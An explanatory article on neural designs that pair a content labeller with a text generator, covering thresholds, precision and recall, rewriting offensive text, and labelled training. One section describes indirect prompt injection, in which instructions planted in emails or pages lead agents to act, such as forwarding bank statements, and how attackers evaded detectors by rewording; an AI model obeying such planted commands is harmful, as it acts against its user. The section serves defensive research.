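# Neural network designs that separate labelling unwanted content from generating output

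## What it means to separate labelling from generation

Neural networks that write text learn from very large collections of human writing, which contain insults, private details and instructions for causing harm. A network that imitates the whole collection will imitate those parts too. One family of designs deals with this by splitting the job between two networks. A labeller sorts pieces of text or images into fixed categories, such as "toxic" and "clean", and a generator produces output that depends on the labels.

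Part of the appeal is that recognising an insult takes far less computation than writing an essay. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, report that running their labeller took a small fraction of the computation used to train the generator. Automated sorting of this kind is also common practice. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filters that removed or redacted sexual material and personal data before the language model Beam was trained. The drawback is that the labeller's mistakes carry over to the generator.

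A text x consists of units x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. A unit can be a word, a span of adjacent words, a sentence or a whole document. The labeller assigns each unit xᵢ a category cᵢ from a fixed set C. The generator then draws its output y from p(y | x, c), the probability of each possible output given the text and its labels.

The set C can be very small. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) uses two categories, high-risk and low-risk. *AEGIS* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses five: one for harmless text, two for the beginning and continuation of a mildly offensive span, and two for the beginning and continuation of a severely offensive one. The separate "beginning" categories let the labeller distinguish two neighbouring insults from one long insult. Whatever its size, the set is fixed in advance, and the labeller can only choose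 from it.

### Tokens, loss and the two stages of training

A token is a word or a piece of a word, the smallest item a language model reads or writes. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the step. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of next-token probabilities:

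p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Loss is the number that training is meant to lower. For one token, the standard loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next in the text. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. After each batch of text, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the loss on the same text would be slightly lower.

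Pretraining is the first and by far the longest run of this procedure, and it uses general text. Even the small models in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) were trained on 3.32 billion tokens. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later run on chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers or dangerous requests paired with refusals.

### Where a label can act

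In the sentence "The report is late, you idiot, send it today", the labeller might mark "you idiot" as unwanted and everything else as clean. For simplicity, each word is one token in this example.

The label can be used to change the input to a generator that is already trained. Park and colleagues put the offending span into a written instruction, and a generator with frozen weights rewrites the sentence. If the instruction identifies "you idiot" as the problem, the generator might return "The report is late, please send it today". A cruder system would delete those two words before passing the sentence to the generator.

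It can also act much earlier, on the training text. The bluntest method is to discard the whole document that contains the sentence. Korbak and colleagues tested a version that gives each document the average score of its sentences and excludes it from training if that average falls on the wrong side of a cut-off. A long, otherwise polite email could stay in the training data, because one insult hardly changes the average.

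Gentler methods keep the document. In conditional training, every sentence in the training text carries a marker token for "good" or "bad". Our sentence would follow a "bad" marker, and the developer supplies the "good" marker when the model generates text. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) marks only the hazardous sentences. Token removal works on individual words. The generator trains on "The report is late, ▮ ▮, send it today", where a placeholder replaces each labelled word.

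The text can stay exactly as it is if the label acts on the training loss instead. Let mᵢ be 0 for a token labelled unwanted and 1 for any other token. The loss for the text becomes

L = − Σ mᵢ · log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

and the labelled tokens drop out of the sum. This is loss masking. The generator reads the whole sentence, insult included, and learns to predict "send it today" with the insult in view, but nothing in training rewards it for predicting "you idiot". Rathi and Radford compare this with token removal and point out what each gives up. Masking keeps the surrounding text coherent, at the risk that the generator still forms a working picture of the content it was meant not to learn. Removal closes off that route and leaves holes in the text.

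Lastly, the label can act on the choice of each next token while the generator is writing. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, train a labeller to estimate, from an unfinished text, the chance that the finished text will have some wanted property a. They then combine the two networks' estimates:

p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, a) ∝ p(a | x₁, …, xᵢ) · p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The last factor is the generator's next-token probability, and the one before it comes from the labeller. The sign ∝ means that the products still need rescaling to add up to 1. Suppose the generator has written "The report is late, you" and gives "idiot" a probability of 0.6 and "should" 0.4. If the labeller gives the finished sentence a 0.05 chance of being clean after "idiot" and a 0.95 chance after "should", the products are 0.03 and 0.38. Rescaling gives "idiot" about a 7% chance and "should" about 93%, without changing the generator's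 weights.

A developer can use more than one of these points. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) score their training text for safety, then filter it, rewrite some of the harmful parts and insert marker tokens. They use the same marker to steer the generator as it produces text.

### Which systems fit the definition

The c in p(y | x, c) covers two different situations. When a label acts on the input or on the next token, the labeller has to run every time the system is used, and changing the label immediately changes the output. When a label acts on the training text or the loss, it affects the generator's weights. The labeller can then be switched off, but correcting a wrong label requires retraining. Conditional training falls between the two because the labels are used during training, but the generator still needs the "good" marker each time it generates text.

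All of these fit the definition strictly, because the label changes what the generator produces. A rough test is whether the generator would write something different if the label were flipped, after retraining if necessary. A filter that inspects a finished answer and withholds it fails this test, because flipping its label changes whether the user sees the answer but not the answer itself. Such filters are the borderline case, and they are very common. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a classifier that OpenAI offers to its customers. It checks text going into and coming out of a language model against eight categories, including hate, violence and self-harm.

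*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020) compares a separate safety filter with safety built into the chatbot itself. According to the paper, the filter's clear advantage is that improvements to it carry over to any chatbot used with it, but a two-part system is harder to share as open source and needs more computing power. The paper also argues that in the long run safety belongs inside a single model, which should understand when it is about to say something unsafe.

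The distinction is not sharp, though. If the system discards each draft the filter rejects and draws new ones until one passes, the answers that reach the user follow the same distribution as if the generator had been conditioned on the "clean" label from the start. Yang and Klein grant that this works in principle but object to the amount of computation. If one draft in fifty passes, an acceptable answer takes fifty drafts on average. In Park and colleagues' system, the labeller checks each rewrite, and a draft that fails goes back to the generator with an instruction to criticise and revise it, for up to three rounds. That is a strict case again, since the verdict on one draft alters the next.

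### Thresholds, precision and recall

Most labellers output a score, which a threshold turns into a category. Units that score at or above the threshold count as unwanted, and the rest as clean. Google's online machine learning course gives the example of a spam filter that catches two emails at a threshold of 0.5 but only one, which scored 0.99, at a threshold of 0.95. The score need not be a probability. Lee and colleagues measure how closely a sentence's numerical representation points in a "hazardous" direction, on a scale from −1 to 1, and set the threshold at 0.15. This threshold labels as unwanted 40.5% of the sentences in a collection of biology texts chosen for their hazardous content.

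Precision and recall measure how well a labeller does at a given threshold. Precision is the share of marked units that are unwanted. Recall is the share of unwanted units that the labeller marks. According to Google's course, raising the threshold tends to reduce false marks and increase misses, so precision usually improves while recall falls.

Suppose a text has 1,000,000 tokens, of which 1% are unwanted. The labeller finds 90% of the unwanted tokens and wrongly marks 1% of the clean ones.

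| | Really unwanted | Really clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as unwanted | 9,000 | 9,900 | 18,900 |
| Left unmarked | 1,000 | 980,100 | 981,100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is 9,000 out of 10,000, or 90%. Precision is 9,000 out of 18,900, or about 48%. More than half of the marked tokens are clean, because clean tokens outnumber unwanted ones by 99 to 1 and so even a small error rate produces many mistakes. To reach 90% precision at the same recall, the labeller could wrongly mark only about one clean token in a thousand.

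Raising the threshold would reduce false marks but let more unwanted tokens through. If false marks fell to 990 and hits to 6,000, precision would rise to about 86%, but 4,000 unwanted tokens would get through instead of 1,000.

How much a precision of 48% matters depends on how the label is used. A rewriting system would needlessly edit more than half of the marked tokens. In a system that deletes marked tokens from the training text, the same errors would remove 1% of the clean material, which may be tolerable. It is less tolerable if the errors cluster in particular subjects, as they probably do. Lee and colleagues stress that in fields such as virology, dangerous and useful text share vocabulary and concepts, so the wrongly marked 1% is likely to include a good deal of the closely related science.

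### Why rare content is hard to label

Precision falls further as the unwanted content gets rarer. Markov and colleagues sampled the prompts that users sent to OpenAI's models and found that 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% hateful threats. If the labeller from the table, with the same error rates, checked a million prompts of which 0.04% involved self-harm, it would find 360 of the 400 real cases and wrongly mark 9,996 other prompts, for a precision of about 3.5%.

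Plain accuracy, the share of all units labelled correctly, does not reveal the problem. The labeller in the table is right about 98.9% of the time, but a useless labeller that never marked anything would be right 99% of the time. Markov and colleagues had the same problem when checking their human annotators, whose agreement with the auditors could be almost arbitrarily high because nearly everything was harmless. They switched to auditing a handful of examples per category that were either labelled unwanted or scored above 50% by the model.

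Labelling is usually scored with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low whenever either of them is low. F1 can still overstate how well a labeller finds unwanted content if the clean units count towards the score. Park and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of tokens in the data they used lay inside an offensive span. One of their two labellers reached an F1 of 94% to 97% over all tokens, depending on the language. Its F1 on the offensive tokens alone, which is the score that matters for a generator working from the labels, was 78% in English, 72% in Chinese and 69% in Korean.

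The scarcity of unwanted content also makes the labeller harder to train, because it has few examples to learn from. A random sample of 100,000 prompts would contain about 17 hateful threats. Markov and colleagues therefore supplemented random sampling by selecting for human labelling the examples that their current model scored as likely violations or was most unsure about. This turned up as many as 22 times more unwanted samples. For some categories, they also had a language model write artificial examples.

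The right label also depends on context. "Idiot" is an insult in our sentence but the title of a novel in a library catalogue. Rathi and Radford make the same point about "virus", which can be a medical or a computer security term, and their labeller reads the words on both sides of a token before labelling it. Some cases remain ambiguous however much of the text the labeller reads. Markov and colleagues classify "I will kill you" as violence, but concede that the same words may be unobjectionable in fiction.

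There are four competing views on how to use such labels. The first is to mark unwanted text before it reaches the generator and rewrite or remove it. The second is to train the generator on labelled text of every kind and generate only under the good label. The third is to prevent the generator from learning from content labelled unwanted, and the fourth is to leave the generator unchanged and steer it from outside. Proponents disagree about whether a generator must know the content it suppresses, how accurate and fine-grained the labels must be, and whether the suppression survives further training and hostile users.

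## The case for marking unwanted input, then rewriting or removing it

People who favour marking the input argue that finding the unwanted part of a text and replacing it are separate jobs, and that a generator replaces it better when another network has already found it. A spelling experiment gives a rough idea of the improvement. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Spelling Error Correction with Soft-Masked BERT*, trained a generator to correct Chinese news headlines. When the generator had to find the errors itself, it reached an F1 of 53.8% on corrections. When the researchers told it which characters were wrong and made it pick a different one at each of those positions, F1 rose to 63.6% with the same weights. The generator usually failed by copying errors unchanged. Correcting spelling is similar to removing insults, although misspelt characters are harmless, because both tasks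 require replacing a few units and leaving the rest as they are.

If only labels pass between the two networks, a developer can also train them on different data, replace the generator when a better one appears, and retrain the labeller when the definition of "unwanted" changes. A company that rents its generator from another firm usually can't access the weights, but it can still put a labeller in front of the generator.

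How much of this works in practice depends a great deal on the form in which the label reaches the generator.

### Deleting the marked words

The simplest way to mark unwanted words is to delete them and leave a gap. *Delete, Retrieve, Generate* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2018) uses this method to turn negative reviews into positive ones, and the reverse, while keeping the subject of the review. It relies on the observation that a few words usually carry the sentiment. In "The chicken was delicious", deleting "delicious" leaves "The chicken was", which gives a generator enough context to choose "bland" rather than "rude".

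Their labeller was a word count, so the system is a forerunner of the two-network design and not a full example of it. For a phrase u of up to four words and a kind of sentence v, such as "negative", they computed

s(u, v) = (count of u in sentences of kind v + λ) / (count of u in all other sentences + λ)

with λ set to 1, and marked the phrase if the score exceeded a threshold. A phrase that occurs 31 times in negative reviews and once in positive ones scores 32 / 2 = 16, just over the threshold of 15 that they used for reviews from the website Yelp.

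The method also didn't need matching pairs of positive and negative reviews, which weren't available because hardly anyone writes the same review twice with opposite sentiments. Li and colleagues deleted the positive phrases from positive reviews and trained the generator to restore the original sentence from the remaining words plus the label "positive". To convert a negative review, they deleted its negative phrases and supplied the "positive" label. Their best version also looked up a similar sentence with the wanted sentiment and gave the generator that sentence's marked phrases as suggestions.

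Human raters judged 34% of this version's outputs successful on average across three collections of text, compared with 12% for the best earlier system, which was designed to separate sentiment from subject in the network's internal representation. Human writers' success rate on the Yelp reviews was 75%. Explicit marking was therefore a clear improvement, but the earlier success rate was low.

Li and colleagues also checked whether people edit this way. On Yelp, human writers changed 72% of the marked words and kept 61% of the unmarked ones. In a sample of the exceptions, most of the marked words that people had kept did carry sentiment. The writers had reversed the meaning by changing a neighbouring word, for example by turning "don't like" into "like". A system that deletes every marked word can therefore delete more than it needs to, even when the labels are correct.

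In *Stable Style Transformer*, Lee (2020) replaced the word counts with a neural classifier. The importance of a token t is the drop in the classifier's confidence when t is missing:

importance(t) = p(style | sentence) − p(style | sentence without t)

Suppose a classifier gives "The report is late, you idiot" a 0.95 probability of being toxic. Deleting "idiot" lowers the probability to 0.30, while deleting "late" lowers it only to 0.93. These drops give the words importance scores of 0.65 and 0.02, so Lee's procedure deletes "idiot" first. It recalculates the scores after each deletion and stops when either the classifier's confidence or the share of tokens left falls below a set limit. The confidence limit was 0.7 in most of his tests, so here the procedure would stop after one deletion, leaving a stray "you" for the generator to remove.

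The procedure uses only the classifier's output, so it works with any classifier. However, the classifier must run once for every remaining token before each deletion.

The second limit controls how much of the original text remains. When Lee set it at half the tokens, a separate classifier found the wanted sentiment in 79.5% of the rewritten Yelp reviews. At three quarters, that share fell to 70.4%, but the rewrites were closer to the originals. Their BLEU score, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences two texts share, rose from 39 to 49.

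Some losses do not depend on the limit. When asked to make "these two women are professionals" negative, the system produced "these two women are rude". The word "professionals" contains both praise and a fact about the women, and once it is deleted, the generator cannot recover the fact. Human writers chose "not professionals", which keeps the reference to their being professionals. In another output, a complaint about overpriced food became a remark about reasonably priced service. Lee acknowledges that deleting a word that carries both sentiment and content damages the content.

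### Leaving a tag in the gap

Deletion also works only when there is something to delete. "Send me the data" contains no rude words, but "could you please send me the data" is more polite. *Politeness Transfer* (Madaan, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) uses two networks to handle such cases. The first replaces unwanted phrases with tags or, if there are none, inserts tags where new phrases could go. The second replaces the tags with words.

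Madaan and colleagues took polite sentences from the emails of the energy company Enron, removed the polite phrases, and trained the tagging network to mark where those phrases had been. They trained the generator separately to restore the full sentence from the tagged one. Because the text passed between the two networks is readable, a developer can see which of them made a mistake. Each tag also records its position in the sentence, since "could you please" belongs at the start of a request and "thanks" at the end.

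A classifier accepted about 90% of the sentences produced by each system, this one and the one by Li and colleagues, as polite. The tagged version stayed much closer to the original sentences, with a BLEU score of 70.4 against them, compared with 11.8 for the older system. Human judges also rated it higher on average for preserving content (3.6 versus 2.9 out of 5) and for grammar (3.7 versus 2.0). The generator altered untagged words in only 6.9% of sentences. The tags seem to have helped largely by marking which words to leave unchanged.

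The human ratings deserve more weight than the automatic scores. Madaan and colleagues tested a dummy system that left each Yelp review intact and added "but overall it sucked" or "but overall it was perfect". It scored 91.3% on sentiment and 61.4 on BLEU, higher than their own system on both automatic measures.

The kind of tag also has to suit the task. For Yelp reviews, which usually have a clear sentiment to remove, replacing phrases with tags gave 86.6% accuracy, compared with 53.2% for only inserting tags. For turning factual image captions into romantic or humorous ones, inserting tags was better, with 93.2% accuracy compared with 84.5% for replacing phrases.

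### Passing on the labeller's doubt

A gap or a tag gives the generator a yes or a no, although the labeller usually has a probability. Soft masking passes the probability on. Inside a language model, each token takes the form of an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. There is also an embedding for a blank, which the model has learned to read as "something is missing here". If the labeller gives token i a probability pᵢ of being wrong, the generator of Zhang and colleagues receives

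eᵢ′ = pᵢ · e_mask + (1 − pᵢ) · eᵢ

where eᵢ is the token's own embedding and e_mask the blank's.

This example compares soft masking with a hard mask that blanks out every token above a threshold of 0.7. The token's embedding is (5, 8) and the blank's is (1, 0). Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the effect.

| Labeller's probability of an error | Hard mask | Soft mask |
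|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (5, 8) | (4.6, 7.2) |
| 0.6 | (5, 8) | (2.6, 3.2) |
| 0.8 | (1, 0) | (1.8, 1.6) |

When the labeller gives a token a 0.6 probability of being wrong, the hard mask passes it to the generator without marking it as suspect, while the soft mask moves it more than halfway to the blank. At 0.8, the hard mask erases the token. If the labeller's probabilities are accurate, one in five such tokens was correct, and the generator would have to guess it from the surrounding words. The soft mask leaves a fifth of the original for the generator to use.

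This made a large difference on the headlines. Soft masking gave an F1 of 55.2% on corrections. Hard masking gave 52.7% with a threshold of 0.95, 44.9% with 0.9 and 27.7% with 0.7. The generator without any labeller had scored 53.8%, so every hard mask tested was worse than no mask. This may be because a wrong character contains a clue to the right one. The researchers estimate that about 80% of Chinese spelling errors are characters that sound like the intended one, because people type by pronunciation. Blanking out the character removes that clue, much as deleting "professionals" removed the fact about the two women.

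However, soft masking only partly supports the general case. It improved on the unaided generator by 1.4 percentage points, while perfect knowledge of the errors improved on it by almost 10. The two networks are also no longer independent. Zhang and colleagues trained them together on a weighted sum of their losses, and the blending takes place inside the generator, so the method can't be used with a model that accepts only text.

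### Describing the problem in words

AEGIS, Park and colleagues' system for rewriting offensive text, puts the label into an ordinary written instruction. The generator receives the full original, including the offensive words, along with a description of what is wrong and where. Any model that can follow instructions can do the rewriting. Park and colleagues trained one labeller each for English, Mandarin Chinese and Korean, then attached them to five LLaMA and Qwen generators with 0.9 to 4.3 billion parameters, without retraining the generators.

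The labeller first gives every token a probability for each of five categories. Picking the most likely category for each token separately can produce an impossible sequence. Suppose "you" is clean with probability 0.5 and the beginning of a mild span with 0.45, while "idiot" is the continuation of a mild span with 0.6 and clean with 0.3. The most likely labels are "clean" and then "continuation", but a span can't continue before it has begun. AEGIS therefore adds a conditional random field, a layer that scores whole sequences of labels and rules out impossible ones. In a simplified version that just multiplies the probabilities, "beginning, continuation" scores 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27 and "clean, clean" scores 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so the layer marks "you idiot" as one span.

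AEGIS then drops any span in which no token reaches a confidence of 0.6. It also drops any single-token span, because Park and colleagues found that these tend to be noise. In this example, "you idiot" would narrowly pass the filter, but "idiot" alone would be dropped if the labeller treats the word as one token. The single-token rule therefore also removes some of the plainest insults.

The instruction to the generator lists each remaining span with its position, category, severity and the group it targets, if any. It specifies different treatment for mild and severe spans. Up to three rounds of checking and revision then follow, in which the labeller tests how toxic the rewrite is and how close its meaning is to the original.

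Park and colleagues measured toxicity with an outside scoring service and with their own labeller. The second measure is a lenient test, because the system is built around that labeller. They also had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, grade the rewrites from 1 to 5 on how much meaning they kept and how much toxicity they removed. The table gives the results for the largest generator in each family.

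| Language | Generator | Toxicity score (lower is better) | Meaning kept (1–5) | Toxicity removed (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | LLaMA 3.2, 3.3 billion | 0.32 | 3.03 | 4.43 |
| English | Qwen 3, 4.3 billion | 0.60 | 3.73 | 3.76 |
| Chinese | LLaMA 3.2, 3.3 billion | 0.37 | 2.73 | 3.80 |
| Chinese | Qwen 3, 4.3 billion | 0.58 | 3.26 | 4.23 |
| Korean | LLaMA 3.2, 3.3 billion | 0.48 | 3.00 | 3.53 |
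| Korean | Qwen 3, 4.3 billion | 0.59 | 3.00 | 4.63 |

A grade of 3 means that the rewrite preserved some of the meaning, and a 4 means that it preserved most of it. No generator averaged a 4 in any of the three languages. The two measures of toxicity also contradict each other in Korean, where the larger Qwen model earned the best grade for removing toxicity but the worst toxicity score. At least one of the two measures must be unreliable there, which makes it hard to rank the generators.

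AEGIS also did not clearly beat older systems in English. DetoxLLM, a detoxification model with seven billion parameters, scored 3.60 for preserving meaning and 4.90 for removing toxicity, better than the LLaMA generator on both. ParaDetox, a much smaller model, scored a perfect 5.00 for preserving meaning but only 1.53 for removing toxicity, so it apparently changed very little. Park and colleagues set out to learn when the spans help, and they don't claim to have the best system.

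Their most direct evidence is a comparison of the same pipeline with and without the spans.

| Method | Similarity to the original (0–1) | Toxicity score | Meaning kept (1–5) | Toxicity removed (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spans | 0.82 | 0.84 | 1.87 | 4.37 |
| Spans | 0.90 | 0.35 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Spans and repeated rewriting | 0.88 | 0.25 | 3.19 | 4.66 |

According to the grader, the generator removed slightly more toxicity without the spans than with them, but it did so by changing nearly everything. Its grade for preserving meaning was below 2, which means that little of the original meaning was left. The spans raised that grade by more than a point. Like Madaan and colleagues' tags, they helped mostly by getting the generator to leave more of the text unchanged. Repeated rewriting then improved both grades but slightly reduced the similarity score.

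This supports the view that a generator edits better with exact marks, but it is a single comparison. Park and colleagues do not name the language or generator they used for it, although the middle row almost matches their English results for the smallest LLaMA model. They used small generators because a stronger one might rewrite well enough without the spans to hide their effect, so their results do not show whether a large current model would benefit.

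Their examples also show that rewriting can go wrong even when the system marks the right span. In Chinese, AEGIS turned "Disabled people are a burden to society" into "Disabled people are a part of society". The claim itself was offensive, so no polite wording could have kept it and removed the offence. The rewrite makes the writer say nearly the opposite of what they wrote. In Korean, the system cut an insult aimed at "leftists" but kept the complaint next to it, so the reader can no longer tell whom the complaint is about. In English, it changed a crude "idiot" to "really thoughtless", which conveys the tone fairly well but criticises behaviour instead of intelligence.

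Park and colleagues warn that marking spans explicitly can lead a generator to cut too much or drift from the original meaning if it follows the instructions too aggressively. More rounds of rewriting tended to lower toxicity, especially in languages other than English, but could also lose some of the meaning. They did not use human raters to measure how often either problem occurred, so their examples show only that both occur.

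### Removing instructions planted in documents

Removing unwanted text conflicts much less with preserving meaning when the text is a command from a stranger. Many language models now work as agents, which read emails or web pages and then act for the user by sending messages, booking travel or moving money. In an attack known as indirect prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in one of those pages, and the model may follow it as though the user had given it. The user never wanted the planted command, so a system can delete it without preserving its meaning.

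In this setting, marking the exact words also has an obvious advantage over judging the whole document. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector that blocks the agent whenever it finds something suspicious. No attack succeeded, but the detector raised so many false alarms that an agent built on GPT-4o completed only 7% of its ordinary tasks, down from 69%.

CommandSans labels the tokens that are part of an instruction to an AI system and deletes them before the agent reads the text. In an email, it keeps "Please make the payment by the end of the week", which addresses a person, but deletes a line telling the recipient's email assistant to forward bank statements.

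Das and colleagues chose this category over "malicious instruction" because whether a command is malicious depends on what the user wants, which can't be determined from the document alone. To test this choice, they trained a comparable labeller to mark only malicious text. With that labeller, 21.9% of attacks on GPT-4o still succeeded, compared with 3.5% with the better version of CommandSans. The broader category is easier to recognise and includes malicious commands. A labeller trained on it would presumably also mark a harmless note telling an assistant how to format its reply.

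The labeller is a small model of 279 million parameters that cannot follow instructions, so an attacker cannot order it to ignore the attack. Das and colleagues trained one version on 4,000 samples from ordinary collections of instructions and tool-use data, in which GPT-4 had marked the passages addressed to an AI. They trained a second version, marked with an asterisk in the paper, on the same samples plus 5,431 artificial documents containing attacks.

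The main test was AgentDojo, which has 97 practical tasks, such as managing email and online banking, and 629 attack scenarios. The results below are for the version that had been exposed to attacks.

| Generator | Successful attacks without CommandSans | Successful attacks with it | Tasks completed without it, no attack | Tasks completed with it, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.7% | 3.5% | 69.1% | 77.3% |
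| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 0.7% | 88.7% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 0.8% | 79.4% | 74.2% |

Das and colleagues describe the effect on useful work as insignificant. Of the 97 tasks, each worth about one percentage point, Claude completed four fewer, Gemini five fewer and GPT-4o eight more. Deleting text from clean documents is unlikely to have made GPT-4o that much better, which suggests that changes of this size are partly chance. With the version trained without attacks, Gemini completed eleven fewer tasks, which is harder to attribute to chance.

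The labels can miss attacks that are not written as instructions. On BIPIA, a collection of attacks hidden in emails, tables, news and code, the version trained without attacks reduced the attack success rate from 57.1% to 13.8%. For questions about code, the rate barely changed, from 35.5% to 35.0%. The labeller found the planted commands there but not the harmful code beside them, because code is not an instruction to an AI system. The category was too narrow to cover this kind of attack, so more accurate labelling would not have helped.

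On SEP, which hides questions and instructions in passages of data, the version that had seen attacks cut the attack success rate from 68.3% to 5.7%. SEP also includes a clean original of each document, so the text left after deletion can be compared with it directly. The two matched exactly in 82% of cases. In the other 18%, the labeller had either missed some of the planted text or removed some of the legitimate text.

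Das and colleagues also invited experts to attack an email agent, giving them the source code but not the labeller's weights. The defence reduced the attack success rate from 34.4% to 2.8%. The successful attacks either disguised the command's spelling or reworded it so that it no longer looked like a command. Retraining stopped the disguised spellings. Rewording is a more basic problem because it calls into question what counts as a command.

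*PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) detects commands in a document without defining what a command looks like. It gives the document to a language model, tells the model to follow any instructions in it, and uses the model's attention weights to measure which words it responds to. These weights determine how much each earlier token contributes when the model produces the next one. If the document contains a command, the command's tokens should receive unusually high weights.

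The model produces just one token, which Geng and colleagues found to be enough, and they discard it. For each token k of the document, they average the attention weights within each layer of the model and keep the highest of the layer averages:

sₖ = max over layers l of (1/H) · Σₕ aₖ^(l,h)

Here H is the number of attention heads in a layer, and aₖ^(l,h) is the weight that head h in layer l gives to token k. Each head computes its own set of weights. Taking the maximum over layers matters because only some layers react to commands. Suppose a planted word gets average weights of 0.02, 0.02, 0.40 and 0.04 in four layers, and an ordinary word gets 0.05 in each. Averaging over the layers gives scores of 0.12 and 0.05, while taking the maximum gives 0.40 and 0.05, which are much easier to tell apart.

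Since commands are usually several words long, the program then smooths the scores along the text, looks for peaks and merges those that are close together. It deletes the group with the highest score if that score exceeds a threshold. Then it repeats the process, up to five times, in case the attacker has planted more than one command. Geng and colleagues argue that the attacker faces a trade-off, because a more compelling command attracts more attention and so is easier to find.

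They tested it on long documents of roughly 4,000 to 20,000 tokens from six collections in the LongBench benchmark, including research papers, encyclopaedia articles, government reports, news and code. Before cleaning, with Llama 3.1 8B as the generator, simple planted commands succeeded between 27% and 100% of the time, depending on the collection and the attack. Attacks that automatically tune the planted text against the generator succeeded between 82% and 100% of the time. After cleaning, no attack succeeded more than 4% of the time.

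PISanitizer did little harm to the generator's useful work. On documents without an attack, the generator's scores were the same to two decimal places with and without PISanitizer in all six collections. On attacked documents, PISanitizer brought the scores nearly back to normal. The main exception was code, which scored 0.42 on clean input and between 0.35 and 0.40 on attacked input after sanitizing, so either PISanitizer removed some code along with the injected command or part of the attack remained. Cleaning a document of several thousand tokens and generating the answer took around 1.8 seconds.

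These documents suit the method, though, because Geng and colleagues assume that the material an agent reads is data and generally contains no instructions. That is mostly true of government reports but much less true of recipes or software manuals. A model that has just been told to follow any instructions in the text might well attend strongly to "preheat the oven", and their tests do not cover such cases.

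The defence also adds less protection to newer generators. Unprotected, GPT-5 followed planted commands in 13% of cases on the research papers but at most 1% on the encyclopaedia articles, government reports and news. PISanitizer reduced all four rates to zero.

Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, also use attention to find planted commands, but they take it from the generator that is doing the user's task. Their system, Rennervate, trains a small labeller to combine the attention weights from different heads and from different tokens of the generator's response. The labeller learns which weights are informative, whereas PISanitizer applies a fixed rule. It averages each document token's score with those of its neighbours, then marks the token as planted or clean, and the program deletes the planted ones. If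 the longest unbroken run of planted tokens is long enough, the program also warns the user that the document was attacked.

To train and test the labeller, Zhong and colleagues built a dataset of 100,000 attacked documents with every token labelled, covering five kinds of attack and 300 language tasks. They report that Rennervate outperformed 15 commercial and academic defences across five language models and six datasets, without disrupting the applications' normal functions. They also report that it worked on kinds of attack it had not been trained on.

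The three defences separate the labeller from the generator to different degrees. CommandSans reads only the text, so a developer can put it in front of any model. PISanitizer needs attention weights, but they can come from a different language model than the one doing the user's task. Geng and colleagues used the freely available Llama 3.1 8B to protect GPT-5. Rennervate needs the generator's own attention weights, which a company that rents a closed model cannot obtain.

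## The case for training on labelled content and generating under the good label

Cleaning the input doesn't change what a generator learned in training. A chatbot can answer a polite message with an insult because the text it learned to imitate included insults. Supporters of labelled training would leave the insults in the training text, label them, and then ask the generator only for non-insulting text.

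An ordinary generator learns a mixture. If a share b of its training text is bad, it learns

p(x) = (1 − b) · p(x | good) + b · p(x | bad)

and roughly a share b of what it writes without a prompt will be bad too. A generator trained with labels learns the two parts separately, so the developer can ask for p(x | good) alone. The labeller's misses limit how far this can go. In the million-token example, 1,000 of the 981,100 unmarked tokens were really unwanted. A generator that imitated the unmarked text perfectly would therefore still produce about 0.1% unwanted tokens, down from 1%.

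Discarding the marked text would have the same limit, because a generator trained only on unmarked text would also imitate those 1,000 tokens. The argument for keeping the marked text is that real generators learn imperfectly from limited data. A toxic forum post also contains grammar, facts and reasoning, and the generator can use these in polite text because the same weights handle both. The drawback is that the generator can still write toxic posts, and anyone who controls the label can request them.

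### Separate branches for supported and unsupported words

An early version of the idea dealt with false statements instead of toxic ones. Rebuffel, Roberti and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation*, trained a generator to turn tables of facts into sentences. Their main dataset, WikiBio, pairs 728,321 such tables from Wikipedia articles with each article's first sentence. About 62% of those sentences mention something missing from the table, so a generator that imitates them learns to produce unsupported statements, which researchers call hallucinations.

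The labeller gives every noun, adjective and number in the sentence a score for how well the table supports it. A word that appears in a table entry scores 1. Any other word gets a score based on n, the number of times it occurs together with that entry across the whole collection:

score = ((n − 5) / (M − 5))²

M is the highest number of times any word occurs with that entry, and words that occur with it 5 times or fewer score 0. If M is 45, a word that occurs with the entry 35 times scores about 0.56, and one that occurs 25 times scores 0.25. The labeller keeps each word's best score over all entries, then averages the scores within each statement so that words expressing one idea share a label. It labels words with an average above 0.4 as "supported". The method is mostly counting, although neural networks do the grammatical analysis. Compared with human judgements, the labels had a precision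 of 80.6% and a recall of 59.8%.

Rebuffel and colleagues then split the part of the generator that writes the sentence into three parallel networks, or branches, for content, hallucination and fluency. Each branch produces its own internal state d, a list of numbers from which the generator predicts the next word. The generator uses a weighted sum of the three:

d = w_content · d_content + w_hallucination · d_hallucination + w_fluency · d_fluency

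During training, the label of the current word sets the weights. In "Giuseppe Mariani was an Italian art director", the table supports every word except "Italian".

| Situation | Content | Hallucination | Fluency |
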